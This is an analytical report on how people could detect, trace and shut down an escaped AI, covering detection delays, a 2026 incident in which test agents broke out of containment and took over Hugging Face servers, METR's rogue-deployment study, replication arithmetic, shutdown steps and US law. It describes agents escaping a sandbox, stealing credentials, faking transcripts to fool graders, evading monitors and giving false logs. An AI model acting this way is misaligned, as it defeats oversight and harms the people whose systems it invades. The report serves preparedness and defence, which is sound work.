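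Money could also matter. FireEye lost control of Srizbi because it could not keep paying for domain names, and the Conficker group relied heavily on volunteers working nights and weekends. An AI that earned or stole enough to rent machines could outlast such defenders. But payments leave records, and police seized Qakbot's cryptocurrency along with its servers.

Of these cases, Conficker is probably the most like an escaped AI. It grew slowly enough for people to organise against it, and its author changed tactics when they did. But its pursuers faced only a handful of versions in five months, and an AI might change its methods much more often. Nobody has tested how quickly an AI would adapt to being pursued, because the AI-driven programs in published experiments have spread through networks with no defenders.

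## How long copies go unnoticed

Pursuers can't remove an escaped AI's copies until they learn that the copies exist. The copies have to leave a trace, such as an unusual log entry, and someone has to notice it, understand what it means, and tell someone with the authority to act. Investigators also have to find out which AI they are dealing with and where it came from, because otherwise they can't tell where else to look.

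The times for these steps add up, so one slow step can cancel out the time saved by the fast ones. An alarm that sounds within a second achieves little if the person on duty explains it away. Something like this happened at OpenAI in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was training and testing the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got their software from an internal package server. They all used the same login, so each could leave files there for others to read. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server on 12 May asking others to upload the file. More agents found such notes and began writing their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the server, partly by following what they had read on it.

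The agents did not copy out their weights in any published account, so OpenAI could end the episode by stopping its own runs. But the case is the best record of how long people take to notice and understand AI agents acting without permission.

An OpenAI team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the agents carried on. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before.

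On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigated the next day, found the takeover, took the server offline and rebuilt it with the known flaws fixed. The incident leaders still did not realise that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday, 11 July. They had administrator access to several groups of its servers less than 13 hours after first running a command there, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July over what seemed to be a separate matter, and OpenAI connected the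 two on 20 July.

| Step | What happened | Date | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | An agent leaves a note asking for a file | 12 May | 0 |
| Someone sees it | An OpenAI team observes the notes and the internet access | About 26 May | 14 |
| Someone partly understands it | Responders trace an alarm to agents using a message board | 27 June | 46 |
| Someone with authority acts | OpenAI begins to stop the test | 19 July | 68 |
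| Investigators identify the source | OpenAI and Hugging Face match their evidence | 20 July | 69 |

The delay was 69 days counted from the first note on 12 May, 12 days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, and nine days from the break-in at Hugging Face. The longest count seems fair even though the first note came from a different training run, because OpenAI found that the model behind most of the July attack had trained while the earlier message board was open, and that its training had rewarded it for finding unofficial ways to communicate. Acting on the notes in May might well have prevented the July attack.

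### Where the time went

The agents left many traces. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risk.

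Most of the delay came from people misunderstanding what they had seen. The staff who investigated the alarm in June knew that agents were probing the network and exchanging messages. But an agent that probes a network during a hacking test seems to be doing its job, which is presumably why tracing the alarm to ExploitGym appeared to settle the matter. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

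The repair in early July closed the flaws in the server, but the agents still had a reason to look for new ones. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to pick out serious security alerts. The company afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

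Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done. It used AI agents to analyze its log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because the log was full of attack code and their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Pursuers without such a model ready could lose time in the same way.

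Even a well-understood alarm takes time to act on. On 19 July, OpenAI's alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords and keys from OpenAI's internal store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. An escaped AI whose copies doubled every hour would have gone from one copy to nearly 50 in that time.

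The two companies identified the source partly by luck. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its investigation. If an escaped AI attacked from stolen machines, there might be no second company with matching records.

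Outsiders can wait much longer to hear about an incident. In May, OpenAI agents also turned an old German-language wiki into a message board, and some posed as its administrator. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that this became public only around the start of September and that OpenAI had apparently known for months. A developer that keeps an incident to itself may be able to deal with its own agents, but others won't know to check their machines.

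### How far the record can be trusted

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine it.

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They examined events between 26 June and 13 July, focusing almost entirely on the last week. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account, but they say they disclosed any important removal.

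Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

Some of the records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, an agent had made the transcript show one command while it ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the software that scored their answers, and there was little sign that they were trying to fool people. An AI trying to hide from people could use the same ability, so pursuers need at least one set of records that it cannot reach.

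OpenAI has since expanded its use of software that scans its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and at least nine days before the alarm of 19 July. The estimate is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But a developer can read a model's reasoning only while the model runs on machines the developer controls, so people pursuing an escaped copy have to rely on what they can see from outside.

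### The signs a running copy gives off

Moving the weights is probably the most noticeable thing a copy does. If 54 gigabytes leave a server that normally sends only text, a simple limit on outgoing data can raise an alarm. But if the model is open-weight, the new machine can download the files from a public site, as many legitimate users do every day. Once it has the weights, a copy needs little bandwidth. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes of text a second, far less than a phone call.

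The owner of a stolen chip may notice that someone else is using it. Heavy use of a rented chip is expected because the customer is paying for it, and the cloud company usually has no reason to look at what is running. Copies can also be hard to notice on shared research clusters. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small part of the normal load.

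A copy running in a house is easier to detect from its electricity use than one in a data centre. An A100 GPU draws up to about 400 watts. Running at that level all month, it would use nearly 300 kilowatt-hours, enough to stand out on a household bill. In a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, the same GPU would account for 0.0004 per cent of the load, and even a thousand copies would add only 0.4 per cent.

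Payments leave records that last longer, but the rent for one A100 GPU looks like any small customer's bill. Paying with a stolen card may expose the copy when the cardholder complains. If the copy pays on time with money it earned, the cloud company has little reason to investigate.

Even a detector that combines these signs can flag mostly legitimate users, because they far outnumber escaped copies. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers who run AI models, and ten of them are escaped copies. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 1,010 accounts. Only about ten of those would be copies, and the company would have to investigate every flagged account or cut off about a thousand paying customers.

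A copy's actions on other people's systems may be easier to spot. OpenAI's alarms went off because agents probed a network, overloaded a server and made unusual requests for access. An AI that spreads by breaking into machines has to keep doing such things, so it is probably easier to detect than one that rents them.

### How long intruders usually last

The time companies take to discover human intruders gives a rough idea of how long an escaped AI's copies might go unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the investigations that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, carried out in 2025. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before and longer than the ten days that Air and colleagues cite.

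That median combines very different kinds of intruder. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, which lowers the median. For espionage cases, in which intruders try to stay hidden, the median was 122 days, the same as for North Koreans who had got remote technology jobs under false identities. These workers may be the closest human equivalent to an AI that earns money online, because they do real work through accounts their employers have approved.

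The figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true delays are probably longer. In 48 per cent of the cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outside source, sometimes the attackers themselves. An escaped AI that harmed nobody and demanded nothing would give outsiders less reason to alert the victim.

Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median largely to intruders who hide in equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, where standard security software does not run. Intruders who used one program, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the program got in was gone by the time they found it. A large AI model could not run on a router, but it could keep stolen passwords or a small program there and use them to return after pursuers removed it from the main servers.

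A late discovery would cause the same trouble for anyone pursuing an escaped AI. The oldest logs are most likely to show where the first copy came from and which machines it contacted. Without them, the pursuers might have to search everywhere.

Kutscher advises companies to treat minor alerts as early signs of a serious attack, because criminals now move quickly. The group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group in 2022, but 22 seconds in 2025. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June was such an alert and came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

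### Hiding and growing at the same time

In its 2024 "rogue replication" scenario, METR argued that escaped agents could spread over many small, hidden clusters of chips, and that authorities would find it impractical to shut them all down. If each cluster looks like an ordinary small business that rents servers, finding one does not reveal where the others are.

The usual reply is that a population of copies has to act to grow, and the more it does, the more people it encounters. A thousand copies on rented A100s would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, or roughly $9 million to $18 million a year. The money has to come from customers, who may complain, or from victims, who may call the police. Large payments through a few accounts attract attention, and spreading them across a thousand accounts means passing a thousand identity checks.

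The more copies an escaped AI makes, the sooner one of them is likely to be discovered. Suppose a single copy had an even chance of staying hidden for 122 days, like the spies in Mandiant's cases. It would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a year. With ten such copies, each equally likely to give itself away, the median time until the first was discovered would be 12 days.

If the copies multiply, discovery comes sooner still. When a population starts from one copy and grows steadily, its size at the median time of first discovery is about

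1 + 0.69 × T/D

where T is the median time that a single copy stays hidden and D is the doubling time. With T at 122 days and a doubling time of three days, someone would typically discover a copy after about 15 days, when there were 29. With T at 14 days, it would happen after about six days, when there were four. Copies that are nearly nine times better at hiding therefore gain only about eight days.

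With fast copying, the first discovery would come much sooner, but far more copies would exist by then. If the population doubled every hour and T were 122 days, the first discovery would come after about 11 hours, when there would be some 2,000 copies.

The formula assumes that each copy is equally likely to give itself away at any moment, independently of the others. It also covers only the first discovery, which may not lead to a prompt response. The person who finds the first copy may think it is an ordinary intrusion, remove it and tell nobody. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between a team first seeing the message board and the company beginning to stop the agents.

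METR's argument is stronger on what happens after one copy is found. Finding it helps pursuers find others only if the copies share something, such as an account, a payment method or a way of communicating. Copies that share nothing are hard to trace from one another, but they also can't pool money or divide up work, and they lose any benefit from numbers of the kind Crawley and Tanaka describe.

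The Hugging Face agents chose to cooperate. Their message board let them achieve things that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have done. It also recorded nearly everything they told one another, which let the investigators trace messages to the agents that wrote them. When OpenAI finally acted against the agents, it disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, all on a server OpenAI owned. Escaped copies could use public websites instead, as some of these agents also did, but the websites' owners could then find the messages.

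Larger models are harder to hide. A model with ten times as many weights as Kimi K2, compressed to the same degree, would take up five terabytes and need about eight linked servers with eight chips each. Many customers rent a single eight-chip server, but fewer rent systems this large, so a cloud company could check all of the larger systems much more easily.

METR's scenario is therefore most convincing for a small population that grows slowly or not at all. People would probably notice a large one, though by then it might have too many separate hiding places for anyone to clear. The AI could also take a middle course, growing quietly until it had the resources it wanted and accepting discovery after that.

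### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An AI could also run unauthorised copies without leaving its developer's servers, where it would have access to some of the best chips. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In early 2026, it studied whether the most capable agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. METR had access to internal models and unpublished company information for the study.

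METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. One reason was that they were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

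The reassuring part applies only once a company is investigating. To test what might happen before that, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and plans. Since the models of the time had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, METR concluded that it would be very difficult for those models to do the same.

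The events at OpenAI a few months later fit both parts of the finding. Agents communicated and reached the internet without permission for weeks while nobody was looking for them. After the alarm of 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test within hours, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more, little-used version. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding. OpenAI overlooked it on its own servers for six days during an emergency, so pursuers searching other people's machines should expect to miss some copies too.

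METR's finding is now most of a year old, and the leading models have improved a lot since. It is also weak evidence about copies that have already left a company, because pursuers outside the company cannot read every log as its own investigators can.

### When nobody knows who is attacking

A government that discovers an attack still has to decide who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise in which RAND, a US research organisation, explored this problem. In each of four runs, participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to work out what it meant for national security, discuss the options and recommend a response.

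The participants did not know at first who was responsible, and they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. For example, a government that blamed China might retaliate, while one that blamed an escaped AI would want China's help to find copies on Chinese machines. Retaliating first could make that help impossible to get.

The officials therefore had to choose between waiting for better evidence and acting on a guess. Waiting may do little harm beyond the damage done in the meantime if the attacker is a person or a state, but an AI that copies itself may be making more copies while the officials deliberate. Participants therefore considered it very important to identify the attacker quickly, and rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks was one of the three capabilities they most wanted. The others were infrastructure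 that could withstand an attack and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

Many participants thought the United States could not respond adequately with the resources it had. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI really was responsible, because in the scenario it had already spread so widely. They were pessimistic partly because the exercise began after the attack had gone global. Their views are therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to respond to an escape noticed while only a few copies exist.

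An escaped AI could also make itself harder to identify by leaving false clues pointing to a state or a criminal gang. The agents at Hugging Face are not known to have tried this, and the two companies were willing to share what they had found. It still took four days from Hugging Face's announcement to establish whose the agents were.

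## Switching copies off: accounts, data centres and electricity

Once pursuers know where a copy is running, someone has to stop it. Colgan and colleagues set out six escalating steps for doing so, from watching the system more closely to cutting off a building's electricity. The later steps are less targeted and cost more, so pursuers would normally try the earlier ones first.

The study concludes that US officials could not quickly and lawfully carry out the last step. If a company refused to stop an AI, the realistic route would be a court order, and cutting power from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". These conclusions apply to a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and that its developer cannot switch off. In a far worse emergency, officials might set the legal obstacles aside.

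### The six steps

The developer and the deployer, the company that puts the model to work, are responsible for monitoring. Monitoring alone doesn't stop anything, but every other step depends on it. It fails if the AI hides what it is doing or if nobody watches carefully enough. Colgan and colleagues see signs in tests that agents may be able to get around monitoring, though most of the delay at OpenAI came from people misreading what they saw.

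Next, the developer or a cloud company can disconnect the system from the network and revoke its credentials (the passwords, keys and accounts it uses). This stops a copy that rents its machine or sends requests to a company's model. A copy running its own weights on a hacked server keeps running, although it loses whatever the credentials gave it access to. The step fails if the AI holds credentials that no human knows about, and agents have already acquired such credentials. OpenAI's agents read 956 passwords and keys in one afternoon. At a minute each, staff would need about 16 hours to cancel them. Cancelling everything at once is faster but locks out the company's own people and services.

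The developer can also shut down the model for everyone. This stops every agent that relies on the developer's servers, wherever its instructions are stored, but not copies running on other people's machines. Paying customers lose the service too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is rapidly coming to depend on AI for its core functions, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A developer whose model helps to run hospitals or power companies would have good reason to hesitate before shutting it down. A shutdown can also be incomplete, as OpenAI found when it overlooked one version of a model on its own servers for six days.

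If the developer cannot stop a copy, the operator of the data centre can switch off the machine, the rack or the whole building. This works on any model, including an open-weight one, and switching off a whole building also stops copies there that nobody has noticed. But the operator may refuse, be unreachable, or have lost control of its systems to the AI. A court order can overcome a refusal, but it takes time.

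The fifth step is to force other companies to cut the building's network connections. The companies include the transit providers that carry traffic between networks, the internet exchanges where networks meet, and the colocation operator, which rents data-centre space to many customers. A copy that loses its connection keeps computing but cannot spread beyond the building. But the pursuers have to cut every connection. If a building has ten and each has a 95 per cent chance of being cut in time, the chance of cutting all ten is about 60 per cent. Colgan and colleagues describe the available legal powers as "ill-suited, untested, or both".

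Finally, a utility, a grid operator or the government can cut off a data centre's electricity. This fails if the data centre has backup power, or if the AI can use computers outside US jurisdiction.

Pursuers would reach this last step only if the developer was unwilling or unable to act, the AI had taken over the systems meant to control it, or people could not agree quickly enough that control had been lost. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures would not be independent, because a capable AI could cause all of them by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. Nobody has seen an AI do anything this elaborate.

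### Backup power

Data centres have batteries and generators so that a power cut does not interrupt service to their customers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Ordering the utility to cut the power would therefore not stop the computers until the generators ran out of fuel.

Suppose a site has enough generator fuel for 48 hours and its network connection still works. Over a line of one gigabit per second, the 54-gigabyte model from Palisade's tests could copy itself to other sites about 400 times before the generators stopped. Pursuers should therefore cut the network first. Cutting the power then becomes more useful, because an isolated copy can't spread while the fuel runs down, and police can turn back fuel deliveries. Someone with access to the building could also switch off the generators,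 but could just as easily switch off the computers.

Disconnecting many data centres at once could endanger the grid, because supply has to match demand from second to second. In Virginia in 2026, more than three gigawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that reliability rules do not yet account for this behaviour. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, points to an earlier case in 2024, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation investigated, and expects mandatory rules soon. Those rules would make data centres stay connected through brief disturbances. They would not provide a new way to turn a data centre off, but grid operators would learn more about how such large customers behave. A planned disconnection could be gradual, which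 would be safer for the grid but would slow down the people pursuing the AI.

### What US law allows

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates transmission and wholesale sales of electricity between states, while the states regulate retail sales, local distribution and utilities' obligation to serve their customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A data centre that buys power from its local utility is a retail customer, so authority to disconnect it would lie mainly with one state, even if the AI inside was attacking hospitals in many others.

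Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that the rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. They also don't cover the possibility that something happening inside a computing facility could need an emergency response because of its effects thousands of miles away.

Federal officials have used their emergency powers over electricity to prevent blackouts. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy require companies to generate, deliver or transmit power. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*, the Secretary used it on 18 May 2026 to help PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia. PJM may order data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort when rolling blackouts are likely or under way. *Emergency order by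 US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that also allows a distributor to move large customers to backup power. These orders leave the computers running, but pursuers of an escaped AI would need them shut down.

The remaining option is to go to court. A judge would probably want evidence that the AI was out of control and running in that particular building, and the building's owner could dispute both. Heatmap News notes that the process could take long enough for the AI to copy itself to another site.

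Evidence of where a copy is running may be the hardest to get. An internet address usually identifies the company that provides the connection. That company's records identify a customer, who may be renting the machine to someone else. If investigators had to ask three companies one after another, and each took a day to answer, a population of copies that doubled every three days would have doubled by the time they identified the building.

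In practice, many operators would probably switch off a machine if the government or a victim phoned to ask. OpenAI and Hugging Face both acted without being ordered to. The gap in the law matters most when an operator doubts the evidence, fears a lawsuit from its customer or could lose a lot of money.

### An agent on leased hardware

Colgan and colleagues work through a case in which several steps fail. A developer licenses the weights of a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It starts extracting payments that it calls consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders do.

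Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs. Revoking credentials doesn't stop the agent either, because it has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account and nobody has a complete list of them. The developer cannot shut down the model because the licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

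The data centre's operator could still switch off the leased machines within minutes if it knew which ones to choose. But strangers would be accusing a paying customer, and that customer would check its logs and honestly deny the accusations. A cautious operator might wait for a court order. It might act sooner if pursuers asked it to disconnect only those machines from the network, which would stop the intrusions, preserve the evidence and be easy to reverse. Cutting the building's grid supply would threaten every other tenant, and the generators would keep the agent running anyway.

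The example makes the pursuers' job easier by assuming that the agent stays in one place, on hardware that its deployer leases. The agent has weeks to act and access to hundreds of organisations. Suppose it had reached 300 organisations and one in twenty owned a machine that could run it. If the agent had put a copy on each of those 15 machines, switching off the leased hardware would stop only one of the 16 copies.

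### Which copies each step reaches

The table sorts copies by where they run. It assumes a complete copy with its own weights.

| Where the copy runs | Monitoring | Revoking credentials | Shutting down the model | Shutting down the facility | Cutting the network | Cutting grid power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once backup power runs out |
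| Rented cloud machine | If the cloud company looks | Yes, by closing the account | No | Yes | Yes | Once backup power runs out |
| Hacked server | If the owner looks | Partly | No | Yes, through the owner or host | Yes | Once any backup runs out |
| Private hardware | Rarely | Partly | No | Only through the owner | Yes, through the internet provider | Usually at once |
| Machine in an uncooperative state | Only from outside | Partly | No | No | Only at outside connections | No |

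A rented machine is probably the easiest place to stop an escaped copy, because the cloud company can close the account without entering anyone's premises or getting a court order. The hard part is knowing which customer to cut off. The owner of a hacked server will usually want the copy stopped, but it can return unless the owner also blocks the way it got in.

Private hardware is different because the owner may want to keep the copy running. Someone who runs an escaped AI at home for profit will not switch it off on request, and police would generally need legal authority to enter. Few homes have backup generators, so cutting grid power would work well there, although it works badly against data centres. However, it would leave the household without heating or refrigeration, and a copy on a laptop could run for a few more hours on battery.

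If a copy is running in a country that won't cooperate, pursuers can act only on what it uses in other countries, such as bank accounts, cloud services and network links.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar loss of control over agents in ordinary business use. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can stop them all. When several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, each can stop only its own and has to rely on the others to stop the rest. On the open internet, there is no central authority to ask. As an escaped AI spreads from its developer's servers to rented and hacked machines, the people trying to stop it lose control in much the same stages, within a few hours or days.

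### When the AI copies itself faster than people can act

Colgan and colleagues leave out systems that can re-establish themselves elsewhere before people order a shutdown, because switching them off would probably fail. They add that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. The exclusion is sound, but the claim about devices is overstated for capable models, which need data-centre chips.

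A single shutdown is enough only if the pursuers can detect the copy, locate it, get permission and shut it down before it makes another. In Palisade's chain, each copy took about 54 minutes. After its alarm of 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping agents on its own servers, where it did not need to find the hardware or ask anyone's permission. At the rate in Palisade's chain, the first copy would have made another before then.

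The ladder is much more useful against slower systems. If a population on household devices doubled every three days, a shutdown one day after the first copy appeared would usually come before that copy had multiplied. A very large model that needs dozens of linked chips may have few places to go, so shutting down a facility could stop it even after a long delay. The ladder is still useful after copies have spread, because pursuers can use it repeatedly, but handling one building at a time may be too slow to keep up.

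### Preparing before an escape

Much of the delay comes from matters that companies and governments could settle in advance. Cloud companies could verify customers' identities before renting them powerful machines, record which chips each customer uses, and staff a phone line that investigators can call at night. An AI would then have to pass an identity check to rent these machines. The agent in the leased-hardware example would pass because it used a genuine customer's account, but the check would still lead investigators to the firm.

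A rule that covered only the largest rentals would miss small copies. If checks applied only to rentals of eight or more chips, they would cover a server large enough for Kimi K2 but not the single A100 that can run Qwen3.6-27B. Checking every customer would close this gap, but it would mean more work, and less privacy for many people who have done nothing wrong. It also wouldn't stop copies from running on hacked machines.

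Standing orders can save more time by setting out who may order what, on what evidence and for how long, so that nobody has to negotiate during the emergency. A sensible first order might be to disconnect a suspected machine from the network for 24 hours, preserve its contents and leave any permanent decision until later. Officials could reasonably give this order on weaker evidence than they would need to shut down a whole data centre, because it is easy to reverse.

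The benefit of acting quickly depends heavily on how fast the copies multiply. At the 2.4-hour doubling time calculated earlier, there could be about a million copies by the time a court order was carried out two days later, if they had enough machines to run on. If the order was carried out within an hour, there would usually be one or two. If the population doubled every three days, there would also be only about one or two copies after two days.

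One order should also be able to cover many machines. A court that issued ten separate orders a day, each for one copy, would have the fixed removal capacity described earlier. If the copies doubled every three days, removals would fall behind once there were 43 copies. Under an order that named the AI's files or behaviour and applied to every large cloud company, the number of removals could grow with the population. Judges would presumably be wary of such a broad order, so its limits would need careful drafting beforehand.

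Rehearsals show whether the plans work. A company could place a harmless test program on its own network, give the response team an incomplete description of it, and time how long the team takes to find and stop every instance. The exercise would reveal expired contact details, machines missing from the inventory, and staff who lack permission to turn things off. It would also provide a measured removal rate, which nobody has yet.

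RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Elika Somani and others, proposes a framework for this kind of preparation. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) summarises the framework as emphasising readiness before an incident and coordination among the many parties involved. RAND's definition of loss of control does not require control to be difficult to regain, so responders could begin while the system was still easy to stop.

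### Gruetzemacher's severity classes

Gruetzemacher uses a narrower definition, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Responders need a plan for the extremely costly cases. For the impossible ones, Gruetzemacher recommends working in advance to make them merely costly, for example by ensuring that people can physically shut down energy infrastructure in a way no software can override.

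The framework then distinguishes cases where an AI intentionally undermines human control from accidental loss of control, such as when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. It gives three classes of response, based on severity.

| Class | Against an AI that resists | After an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI sent to counter it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a human must approve |
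| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying access to computing, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects accepted to prevent extinction | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of infrastructure that crosses borders |

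Most steps on Colgan and colleagues' ladder belong in Class 0 because they act on particular systems and buildings. Even the last step, cutting the electricity to one data centre, is far milder than Class 2, in which a loss of power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic measures that stop activity quickly and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading, and nuclear plants use them to shut down reactors. If an AI resists, people need to escalate deliberately instead, authorising each move and checking its effect, because the AI will adapt.

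This division is a poor fit for an AI that copies itself quickly. Such an AI may well resist, which would put it in the column for deliberate escalation. But if its copies double every hour, officials who meet for half a day will face about 4,000 times as many copies as when they started. Automatic isolation would have to come first, and deliberation afterwards. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap and notes that events could move faster than human decisions, so the framework could accommodate this change.

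For the pursuit, it is more useful to distinguish containment from what Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by denying it data centres, networks, power, production or robots, but the AI may survive. Neutralisation removes the threat before people restore those services. If they restore them too early, for example by reconnecting a company's servers after one clean scan, dormant copies can start again.

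The framework does not cover detection, although Gruetzemacher expects the response to work even if detection works poorly. That may be true of shutting down a whole network, which stops copies whether or not responders have found them. It is much less plausible for Class 0, where responders have to know which systems to isolate. Poor detection would push them towards the more destructive classes.

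Gruetzemacher also argues for stockpiling food and medicine and making power supplies more robust, so that society can better survive the countermeasures. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect the harm to be manageable. Gruetzemacher suggests that these preparations might even deter an AI from attempting a takeover, though this assumes the AI would weigh its chances much as a rival state would.

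### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, the same week OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models from answering requests, end or suspend users' access, and shut the models down altogether.

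It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others through an online service and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

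The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would check that it had complied.

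A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company with $500 million a year in AI revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be ruinous. For a company with $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, perhaps less than a shutdown would cost. The government could also sue, which might worry a large company more.

The bill would allow action early in an escape. Qualifying incidents include a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a shutdown, even if nobody has been hurt. Other unintended conduct qualifies if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and in that time one copy could become 32 if the population doubled every three days.

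The bill also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the exclusion may cover that attack. A lawyer could argue that an attack on an outside company is no longer part of the test, but Congress could settle the question with clearer wording.

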